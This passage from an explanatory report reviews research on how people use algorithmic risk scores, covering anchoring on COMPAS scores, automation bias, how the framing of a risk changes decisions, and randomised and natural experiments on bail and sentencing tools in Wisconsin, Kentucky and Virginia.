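| Follows it in half the cases, chosen at random | 50 | 50 |
| Follows it in the routine cases and 20 others | 70 | 72 |
| Follows it in the routine cases only | 50 | 80 |

The officer who chooses at random follows the tool exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, but gets 30 more cases wrong. An average weight on advice can hide the same problem, because an officer who gives good and bad scores equal weight can still have a sensible average.

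### Real and altered scores

Vaccaro (2019), in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, tested real and altered scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment program that some American courts use. Online participants read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Those who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time, and those who also saw the real COMPAS scores were right 51.0%, which was not a significant difference. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time, so participants would have done much better by copying its predictions.

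In another experiment, Vaccaro raised or lowered the scores that participants saw by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated the defendants themselves, and their ratings averaged 5.96 in the high-score group and 3.88 in the low-score group. Vaccaro describes the low group's ratings as 42.3% lower, but that figure divides the difference by the midpoint of the two averages. Divided by the high group's average, the difference is 35%. Each defendant's two altered scores were at most six points apart, so the gap between the groups' average ratings was at least a third of the gap between the scores they saw.

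Altered scores changed people's ratings, but real scores didn't improve their accuracy. The likely reason for the difference is that the accuracy figures came from yes-or-no predictions, which people can leave unchanged while they revise a number. In a 2021 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, participants who saw a tool's estimate moved their own risk estimates 37% of the way towards it on average, but changed only about 10% of their yes-or-no predictions.

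Vaccaro concludes that risk scores act as anchors. The experiment shows that the scores caused the difference in ratings, and participants noticed this influence only some of the time. But they believed they were seeing real COMPAS scores and never learned who had reoffended, so they had little chance of discovering that anything was wrong. Someone who trusted COMPAS a sensible amount would also have partly followed the altered scores. The experiment does show that people in this position won't reliably correct a faulty score, whether or not they are being irrational.

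### Can people tell a good score from a bad one?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen ran a larger test of whether people adjust their reliance to a tool's accuracy. Online, 1,156 participants each estimated risks for 40 defendants awaiting trial, and 732 others did the same for 40 loan applicants. Some saw only a profile of each person, and the rest also saw a risk score, presented in one of five ways. Green and Chen graded each estimate with a version of the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect estimate therefore scores 1.

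Simply showing people the tool's prediction closed much of the accuracy gap between unaided participants and the tool: 46% in judgments about defendants and 68% in judgments about loans. People therefore learned from the scores, though they would have been more accurate if they had always adopted the tool's prediction.

Participants were poor judges of the tool, however. Green and Chen asked them how accurate they thought it was, and compared their answers with its accuracy on the cases each person had seen. Higher ratings did not go with higher accuracy in any of the ten combinations of setting and presentation, and in three they went with lower accuracy. Participants gave more weight to the tool's better predictions in only one of the ten combinations, where they judged loans and saw an explanation of each score. In three of the five groups that judged defendants, they gave the better predictions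 less weight.

This was a hard test to pass. Everyone in a setting used the same tool, and its accuracy differed between participants only because each had drawn a different 40 cases. Only one of the five groups learned the outcomes. How good a single prediction turns out to be also depends largely on luck. A prediction of 34% gets a Brier score of 0.88 if the man has no new conviction and 0.56 if he has one, and nobody can know the outcome when making the prediction. The results are therefore weak evidence that people can't recognise a bad tool when there are signs of trouble. They do suggest that people can't assess a tool merely by using it, and an officer who never hears how her cases turned out is in much the same position.

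Participants who learned the outcomes became less accurate than others who saw the tool's predictions, because after the first case many of them shifted their estimates towards 0% or 100%, as though a good estimate had to match the outcome.

One of Green and Chen's results is harder to explain as sensible reliance. When the tool predicted a higher risk than unaided participants did, participants who saw the plain prediction gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Green and Chen had found the tool well calibrated, so a difference in its accuracy is unlikely to justify the gap. The Carnegie Mellon researchers looked for a similar effect and did not find one.

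### Does it matter when people see the score?

If a score acts as an anchor, people should end up closer to it when they see it before forming a view. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites Green and Chen and a 2022 paper by Fogliato and colleagues as evidence of this effect. Green and Chen's results fit this claim poorly. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the tool's had the most accurate final predictions, and across the groups, accuracy tended to rise with how often people matched the tool's prediction, so answering first doesn't seem to have made them rely on the tool less.

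The Carnegie Mellon experiment tested whether seeing a score first pulls people's estimates closer to it, and found the opposite. Its 531 online participants estimated the chance that people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. For 25 of the cases, about half the participants saw the tool's estimate together with the profile. The others gave their own estimate first, then saw the tool's and could revise. Those who saw the tool's estimate at the start finished an average of 16.1 points away from it, compared with 13.3 points for those who answered first.

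The researchers suggested that people who saw the estimate immediately may have wanted to show that they weren't just copying it, whereas those who answered first had already shown this. Alternatively, those who answered first may have trusted the tool more after noticing how close it was to their own estimate, although they did not report greater trust. The result counts against the view that the number people see first influences them most. Asking officers to decide before they see the score may therefore not weaken its influence.

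In this study, it is unusually easy to tell how much participants should have relied on the tool. The tool used all the facts in the profiles, along with more detail on past offences, and was right in 66.3% of cases, compared with 57.5% for participants who saw its estimates. Participants had no information of their own to add, so the best weight on the tool was probably close to 1, far above the average of 0.37 they gave it. Participants also varied widely. About 6% always adopted the tool's estimate, 7% never revised their own and 11% always chose the midpoint between the two.

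These participants spent about 15 seconds on each assessment and were not responsible for the result. An officer may know things about a man that no tool has recorded, in which case a weight well below 1 could be right.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a task from their own profession. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. Each time, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

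The AI system made the experts more accurate. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Their reliance on the system, measured by the researchers' version of the weight on advice, was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

A sensible person should rely more on advice when she is rushed, because her own judgment gets worse while the advice stays just as accurate. If time pressure raised the standard deviation of the probation officer's errors from 20 points to 25, the best weight on the score would rise from 0.80 to 0.86. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the small rise in reliance under the countdown as stronger anchoring, but the experts' own estimates also became less accurate, so the rise could be entirely reasonable.

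The AI estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the expert's final answer when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts therefore seem to have had some ability to recognise poor advice, though they still gave it some weight.

This may exaggerate their ability. Advice was more likely to count as good if the expert's first estimate was bad, and an expert who makes an unusually bad estimate often does better on a second attempt without help. That would bring the final answer closer to the truth, and so usually closer to the good advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference arose this way.

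### Is "anchoring" the wrong word?

Collins argues that researchers often use "anchoring bias" for ordinary deference to a source that people have reason to trust. His main example is a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. In the first, the researchers told workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. They then reversed eight of its 36 predictions in the main task, lowering its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had more time disagreed with the reversed predictions more often, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign of reduced anchoring.

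Collins replies that people who have been told a model is 85% accurate, and have seen it perform that well, should follow it. If the advice then turns out to be wrong, the fault lies with what the researchers told them. He also points out that a worker's disagreement with a yes-or-no prediction does not show how the worker reached a decision. The worker may have started from the model's answer and adjusted too little, or deferred to it unless there was a clear reason not to.

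In the second experiment, whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A study that counts only the wrong predictions people accept will therefore make distrust look like an improvement.

Collins thinks the usual problem is too little reliance. He cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), some participants chose to use a statistical model and could change ten of its forecasts. Collins calculates that their changes increased the average error.

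The objection is a good one against Rastogi and colleagues and against Vaccaro's altered scores. It doesn't apply to the wheel or the dice, whose numbers should have had no influence however much people trusted them. People can also rely too little on scores on average and still rely too much on them in particular cases. The officer might need to give more weight to most scores and much less to the few that rest on a mistake in the file.

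### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a system's output without the checking that the available evidence calls for. Researchers first studied it in aviation. It can cause commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a system's advice as one aspect of automation bias, but the two can occur separately. Suppose the entry for drug misuse in the man's file belongs to somebody else, and his score would be 23% without it instead of 34%. If the file also contains a clean drug test that conflicts with the entry, an officer who accepts the 34% without checking the file shows automation bias. Another officer might find the mistake, work out that the score should be 23%, and still settle on 28% because she has the first figure in mind. Her error is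 anchoring, because she checked the file properly. A third officer who accepts the 34% when nothing in the file suggests a mistake is wrong about the man but shows neither bias.

Automation bias can also occur without a number. An officer who skips a file because the tool labelled the person "low" may be making an omission error, even though she saw no number that could anchor her estimate.

A common measure of automation bias is how often people abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a type of genetic test. Experts switched from a correct judgment to the system's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. A review of earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. In 29 assessments, the experts switched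 from a wrong judgment to the system's correct one. The system led to more harmful switches than helpful ones at this threshold, even though it reduced the average error.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the system was right and experts could not make this error, so the rate when the system was wrong must have been higher. But some experts whose first estimate was near 25% would have crossed that threshold on a second attempt even without the advice. The measure also doesn't record whether experts checked the advice, so one who examined the image carefully and was persuaded by a plausible but wrong estimate counts the same as one who copied it at a glance.

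## Does the way a risk is expressed change the decision?

The officer's response to the man's score may also depend on how her agency frames it. Framing means expressing the same risk in different words, units or labels. An agency could frame the 34% in at least seven ways.

| Form | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 34% chance of a new conviction within two years |
| Frequency | Of 100 people with these recorded facts, 34 had a new conviction within two years |
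| Complement | 66% chance of no new conviction within two years |
| Relative risk | 3.4 times the risk of someone with none of the three recorded facts |
| Absolute difference | 24 percentage points above the risk of someone with none of the three facts |
| Rank | Higher score than 73% of the caseload |
| Risk band | Medium |

The percentage, the frequency and the complement give the same estimate, since the officer can work out any one from any other. If she would supervise the man more closely after reading one than after reading another, the wording must have made the difference. The other four forms leave out information. An officer who reads only "3.4 times the risk" can't work out the 34% unless she knows the comparison group's risk is 10%, so she may have good reason to decide differently from a colleague who saw the percentage.

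### "20 in 100" and "20%"

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a hypothetical patient from hospital. Some clinicians read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act in the months after discharge. Others read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so. Of those who read the frequency, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read the percentage.

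The decisions of roughly one clinician in five in the experiment depended on the wording. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. Readers picture 20 violent people when they see "20 in 100", but one person who will probably do nothing when they see "20%". The experiment doesn't show which group decided better, because a 20% risk of violence might or might not justify keeping someone in hospital.

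The clinicians also gave lower estimates of how likely patients were to harm someone when the form had more options at the low end of the scale. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* had reported this effect earlier, and Slovic and colleagues found it again with summaries of real cases. Teaching clinicians how to make such judgments did not remove it. An agency that asks officers for a percentage before showing them the score can therefore lower or raise their estimates by changing the options on the form.

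In one survey, researchers posted 1,487 questionnaires to clinicians and got 409 back (28%). The low response rate doesn't undermine a comparison between randomly assigned wordings, but the clinicians who replied may have differed from those who didn't.

Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, repeated the comparison with 226 experienced clinical psychologists. They reasoned that if frequencies work by evoking images, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. The psychologists who worked in forensic facilities responded to both the frequency and the vivid description, but the others did not. The study therefore replicated the frequency effect only in part, and its team included two of the original researchers.

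Telling the officer that "34 in 100 people with these recorded facts had a new conviction" might therefore make the man seem more dangerous, because she may picture 34 people committing crimes. It also reminds her that the figure describes a group. Nobody knows which effect would be larger among probation officers.

### Chance of violence and chance of no violence

In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) tested whether people decide differently when the same risk is expressed as a probability of violence or of no violence. Participants decided whether to commit a person to a psychiatric hospital against his will. They generally authorised the commitment when they read that he had a 26% probability of violence, but generally chose to release him when they read that he had a 74% probability of no violence. The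 effect was strongest at moderate levels of risk.

A plausible explanation is that each wording directs attention to one outcome. Someone who reads "26% probability of violence" thinks about the violence, and may not consider that the person being assessed is more likely not to be violent. When the risk is very high or very low, one outcome is so much more likely that the wording is less able to change the decision. At the man's 34%, the wording could matter a good deal.

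This case was also hypothetical, and an official who decides real cases has time to do the subtraction. An agency can do it for her by stating that 34 in 100 had a new conviction and 66 in 100 did not. Both outcomes then appear on the page, but she may still give more weight to the new convictions, since people often attend more to bad outcomes than to good ones.

### Relative and absolute risk

The man's risk is 34% with the entry for drug misuse and would be 23% without it. His agency could truthfully report that the entry raises his risk by 11 percentage points (the absolute difference) or by about half (the relative difference).

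A relative increase sounds just as large when the risk is tiny. If drug misuse raised the chance of some very rare offence from 0.23% to 0.34%, that would also be an increase of about half, but it would mean one additional offender in roughly 900 people, compared with one in nine using the man's actual figures. An officer who reads only that drug misuse "raises the risk by half" can't tell these two cases apart.

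Most experiments comparing relative and absolute risk come from medicine, where the number usually describes how much a treatment lowers a risk. A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues found that people thought a benefit was larger, and were more willing to accept the treatment, when they read a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. They did not understand the relative figure any better. Relative increases in reoffending probably also seem larger to probation officers than absolute ones, but this is an inference from studies of patients and doctors.

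A relative risk also depends on who the person is compared with. The man's risk is 3.4 times that of someone with none of the three recorded facts, but about 1.5 times that of someone whose file is the same except that it has no entry for drug misuse. If the report doesn't name the comparison group, the officer may assume the figure compares him with the average person on her caseload.

A rank raises a similar problem. The man scores higher than 73% of the caseload, and an officer who skims the report could mistake this for a 73% chance of reconviction, more than twice the real figure. The rank is still the more useful number for some decisions, such as whom to see first when the officer has 40 people to supervise and ten appointments this week.

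### One label, several meanings

Risk bands are easy to read, but the same label can cover very different risks. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found an example when it examined the country's probation service in 2025. According to its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), staff used the OxRec tool about 43,500 times a year to predict general and violent reoffending. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, they also used Static-99R, a points-based tool.

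| Prediction | Low | In between | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec, any reoffending | Below 30% | 30% to 50% | Above 50% |
| OxRec, violent reoffending | Below 10% | 10% to 30% | Above 30% |
| Static-99R | Up to 7.8% | Two bands, from 7.8% to 19.6% | From 19.6% |

A risk of 34% is therefore "medium" in the first row and "high" in the other two. A man with a 20% risk would be rated "low" for reoffending of any kind but "high" on Static-99R, even though about 80 in 100 men with that result would not be expected to reoffend.

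Using different thresholds can be reasonable, because an agency may want to act on a smaller chance of a rape than of a shoplifting offence. But the software gave staff a percentage only for OxRec. For Static-99R, it showed how many points each item contributed, but not the chance of reoffending that the total represented. An officer used to OxRec could easily take a "high" Static-99R rating to mean that reoffending was more likely than not. The inspectorate warned of such misreadings but didn't measure how often they happened.

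The period a risk score covers also matters. A specimen OxRec result in the report shows a 25% risk of any reoffending within one year and 36% within two, with an overall label of "medium". The one-year figure would fall below the 30% threshold. A label is hard to interpret unless the officer knows which event it covers, over what period, and which percentages it includes.

The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mentioned an OxRec result. They gave the risk band, but only a few gave the percentage, even though the tool's output and the probation staff's reports included both. Readers of the rest can't tell whether "medium" meant 31% or 49%.

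Probation staff could use the percentage to see when someone was close to a threshold. A training podcast suggested that when OxRec put a person in the low band but staff thought the risk was medium, they should check whether the percentage was only one or two points short of the medium band, and take that into account. This is sensible up to a point, because 29% and 31% are nearly the same risk. Staff couldn't make this check with a tool that showed only the label.

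Jurors may also need more than a label. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several formats on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. They judged how risky a hypothetical defendant was, what sentence he should get and whether to release him. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, which summarises the research for practitioners, advises experts to combine formats and include an objective estimate of future behaviour, so that jurors don't overestimate the risk. It also recommends presenting a plan for managing the risk, which neither a label nor a percentage provides.

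Jurors may not let a risk assessment guide them, whatever its format. In *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013), mock jurors decided whether to confine a man under a sexual predator law. Those who chose to confine him found the assessment highly acceptable when it indicated high risk and relatively unacceptable when it indicated low risk, although its substance was the same. They may have judged the assessment by whether it supported the decision they preferred.

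### Does the label itself change decisions?

People labeled "high" risk usually receive stricter treatment than people labeled "low" risk, but this doesn't show that the label affects the decision. The people labeled "high" also have worse records, and an official might have treated them more strictly without any label.

Researchers can separate the two by comparing people just below and just above a threshold, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the man's agency puts the line between low and medium risk at 35%. People at 34% and 35% are almost equally likely to be reconvicted, and on average their files should look much alike, but they get different labels. If the officers' decisions change abruptly at 35%, the likely cause is the label, or something else that changes at the same score.

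The economist Bo Cowgill used this design to study COMPAS, the American risk assessment program whose altered scores influenced Vaccaro's participants. COMPAS sorts its scores into low, medium and high bands. Cowgill found that defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose scores fell just above a threshold between bands spent longer in jail before trial than those just below it. Because the study examined real court cases, it is better evidence about courts than any questionnaire. However, it doesn't show how much the score influences decisions about defendants who aren't near a threshold.

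Such a jump is sometimes rational. A judge who sees only "medium" has to treat the defendant as an average member of that band, because she can't tell that he barely qualified for it. If the average risk is 20% in the low band and 45% in the medium band, she should respond to the label, even though the two defendants on either side of the threshold are nearly identical. The agency causes this error by hiding the score. The judge makes the error herself if she can see both the label and the score but still treats 34% and 35% very differently.

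### From a label to a recommendation

Many agencies attach an action to the label, which makes it harder to tell whether the label or the action influenced the decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to predictions of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011 the state began recommending that they not require money bail (a payment in return for release) from defendants with low or moderate risk. Staff calculated the risk the same way before and after.

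Judges decided not to set money bail about 50% more often in low-risk and moderate-risk cases than they would have without the new policy. Some of that rise might have come from the risk level rather than the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the threshold between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation stayed the same. Albright compared how much decisions changed at that threshold before and after June 2011, and estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the policy. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among moderate-risk cases close to the high-risk threshold.

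Judges could see without any tool that people facing minor charges were low risk if they had no earlier convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points when judges received the recommendation, so they were probably responding to something other than new information about risk.

Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability. A judge who releases a defendant against advice takes the blame if he commits a crime, but if she followed a recommendation, she shares the blame with whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which judges learned what the state wanted and did it. Under either explanation, officials can respond strongly to advice that contains no new information about the person.

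### An instruction or a flag

An agency can also give the same advice in softer words. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians for an online experiment. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

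One group received no advice. The other four received advice from a language model, which the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model would have suggested the police, and no flag when it would have suggested medical help.

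Without advice, participants showed no significant bias. When the biased model gave instructions, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. An odds ratio of 1.54 would turn a 30% chance of a police call into about 40%. The other participants showed similar disparities. When the same model gave flags instead of instructions, neither group showed a significant disparity.

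The wording mattered because people mostly ignored the flags. An instruction from the biased model to call the police multiplied the clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, but a flag from that model had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). This difference is too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that flags reduced each racial or religious disparity is weaker. For African-American men, the clinicians' odds ratio was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags, but both figures are uncertain enough that chance could explain the gap.

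Ignoring a flag helps only when the flag is wrong. Flags from the unbiased model raised the clinicians' odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for instructions. The flags had no significant effect on the other participants. Adam and colleagues note that the clinicians followed unbiased flags but not biased ones, and suggest that the clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model indicated. If so, flags let them use their own judgment. But an agency with an accurate tool would lose some of the tool's benefit by switching from instructions to flags.

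A flag doesn't leave all value judgments to the reviewer either. *Owning Decisions* argues that even systems that only describe a situation don't provide neutral information, because they can favour some goals over others. Somebody has to decide how much risk triggers a flag for violence, and the reviewer sees neither that threshold nor how far above it the case is.

### No format suits every purpose

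Studies of actual decisions have examined labels and recommendations, but the experiments on frequencies, complements and flags all used hypothetical cases. The literature on violence risk is also small. *Communicating violence risk*, a dissertation on judges' decisions about involuntary commitment, identified only four earlier empirical studies of how risk messages affect decisions, three of them by Slovic, Monahan and their colleagues. The frequency effect among clinicians has been partially replicated. Scurich and John's result fits a broader pattern in framing research, but the exact switch from commitment to release at 26% comes from one experiment. The comparison of instructions and flags also needs repeating with officials who handle real emergencies.

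A format that helps people understand a risk can also change what they do about it. Counts are often easier to reason with than percentages, as in the taxi problem, but clinicians in a study by Slovic and colleagues kept more patients in hospital when they saw risks as counts. An agency can't judge which format is best by which one leads to more cautious decisions, because keeping a patient in hospital unnecessarily harms that patient.

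The best way to express a risk depends on what the reviewer has to do. An officer with too few appointments for everyone can work from ranks. A judge deciding whether a risk justifies detention needs to know the probability, the event it refers to and the period it covers. A call handler with seconds to act may need an instruction, if the tool is accurate enough to justify following it. For a man on probation, a defensible wording would be: "Of 100 people with these recorded facts, 34 had a new conviction within two years and 66 did not. This agency calls risks from 30% to 59% medium."

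## Do scores change decisions in courts and public agencies?

Participants in online experiments earn a few dollars for judging strangers, and their judgments don't affect those strangers. When a judge or child-protection worker makes a decision after seeing a risk score, someone may lose their liberty or come to harm as a result. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on criminal courts and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Yet officials often agree with their tools most of the time. Both findings can be true, because an official who agrees with a score might have made the same decision without it.

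### Why agreement doesn't show deference

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the program rates the risk of another attack, and the rating determines how much protection the woman gets. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which investigates algorithms, officers kept the program's rating in 95% of cases. That figure predates VioGén 2, which came into use in 2025 and no longer has the lowest rating, "no appreciable risk".

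The 95% may mean that officers accepted the rating without thinking, or that they might have chosen the same rating without the program, because they had just filled in the questionnaire and knew the answers. Officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so any officer who thought a rating was too high was counted as having kept it.

Agreement also tends to be high when most cases get the same treatment. Suppose a tool recommends routine supervision for 90% of people on probation and intensive supervision for the rest. An officer who never looks at the tool also chooses routine supervision for 90%, and her choices are unrelated to its recommendations. Both will choose routine supervision in 81% of cases and intensive supervision in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. The 78% agreement with a risk tool in Dutch probation is hard to interpret for the same reason.

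*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites research on court officers who adjusted what they entered until the score matched their own view. If a probation officer thought the man with the 34% score was less dangerous than that, she could lower the score to 23% by leaving out the entry for drug misuse. The records would then show that she agreed with a score of 23%.

There is weak survey evidence that some judges defer to risk scores. In a national survey of American judges by DeMichele and colleagues, 63% said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. At least 16% of the judges therefore reported often following the recommendations without reporting that they often agreed with the scores. But the judges were describing their own behavior, and a judge can reach the recommended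 decision for independent reasons.

To measure how much officials defer to a score, researchers need to know what the officials would have decided without it. The most direct way to find out is to hide the score in randomly chosen cases.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers test whether a risk score changes decisions at the first hearing after an arrest. At this hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment in every case, but gave the commissioner the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) said they believed this was the first randomised trial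 of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions.

The first year had 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest. The following percentages come from counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
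| Signature bond, when the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners made the recommended decision in 70% of cases even when they couldn't see the recommendation, so the three-quarters agreement rate in the right-hand column overstates how often they followed the tool. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one decision in 18, with a standard error of 2 points. This is a net increase, so more decisions will have changed if commissioners sometimes reacted against the tool.

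Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions because two changes almost cancelled out, as the last row shows. Commissioners imposed cash bail more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it didn't. A county that looked only at its total use of bail would have missed both changes.

The score had a larger effect in some groups. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds in 45% of cases when they had the score and 58% when they didn't, according to the full trial's summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). An increase in bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

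Outcomes were similar with and without scores. A new crime occurred before the case ended in 28% of cases with scores and 27% of cases without them. There were no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The tool may have been poor at identifying risky people in this county, since people with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail decisions also seem to have made little difference to behaviour. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of people would misbehave under one bail decision but not another, so even a perfect score could have prevented little crime.

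The trial probably doesn't isolate the commissioners' deference to the score, because prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw it and may have changed what they asked for. The same commissioners also handled both sets of cases, so lessons they drew from the scores may have affected the decisions they made without scores, which would make the measured effect too small.

A score may also matter most when other considerations are evenly balanced. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them partly over an attack on his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call", said he would go along with the assessment and ordered the signature bond. Using a score to settle a close case is not obviously a mistake.

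It is harder to say whether the commissioners' decisions became more accurate, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Random assignment still lets researchers compare the error rates of decisions made with and without the tool's recommendations, even though they don't know either rate exactly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement when commissioners saw the recommendations. For missed court dates and violent crime, the recommendations alone had a higher error rate than the commissioners' decisions, whether or not the commissioners saw the score.

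This doesn't show that commissioners predict better than the tool. The error rate treats needless bail and a missed court date as equally bad. Most people don't miss court or commit a crime, so this measure favours whoever imposes less bail. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the commissioners' 25%. A county that considered missed court dates much worse than needless bail might prefer the tool's stricter recommendations.

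### Effects that faded in Kentucky and Virginia

The Dane County trial lasted two and a half years, but officials may use a score differently once it is no longer new. For *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to study Kentucky's 2011 law, which Albright also used to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk level. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people judges released without requiring bail money rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

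The number of people who left jail before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many defendants would have paid their bail anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. The study compares periods before and after a change in the law, so other developments in Kentucky could explain part of the trend, but the trend is still a reason not to judge a tool by its first year.

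Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. In nonviolent felony cases, the aim was to divert people with low scores from jail or prison. In sex offense cases, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Judges could ignore either recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below and just above the score thresholds, as Cowgill did for COMPAS.

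Judges clearly took the scores into account. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Still, fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion received it.

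Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for a risk assessment with those who were not, before and after its introduction. Nonviolent offenders with low scores got shorter sentences and those with high scores got longer ones, but total incarceration did not change. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

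One reason was that youth raised the score, because it predicts reoffending, whereas judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by 12%, both relative to older defendants. Simulations suggest that these relative increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had always followed the tool. A study that measured overrides only by their effect on crime would count much of this leniency as error, even though the judges may have known that young defendants were more likely to reoffend.

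When overriding the tool, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Black defendants also had higher scores on average. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate effect. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk designation.

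Some Virginia judges may not have known the risk assessment tool well enough to use it as its designers intended. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) reports a survey in which only 29% of judges were "very familiar" with the tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. *Judging Risk* found that judges varied greatly in how much they used risk assessment and disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing.

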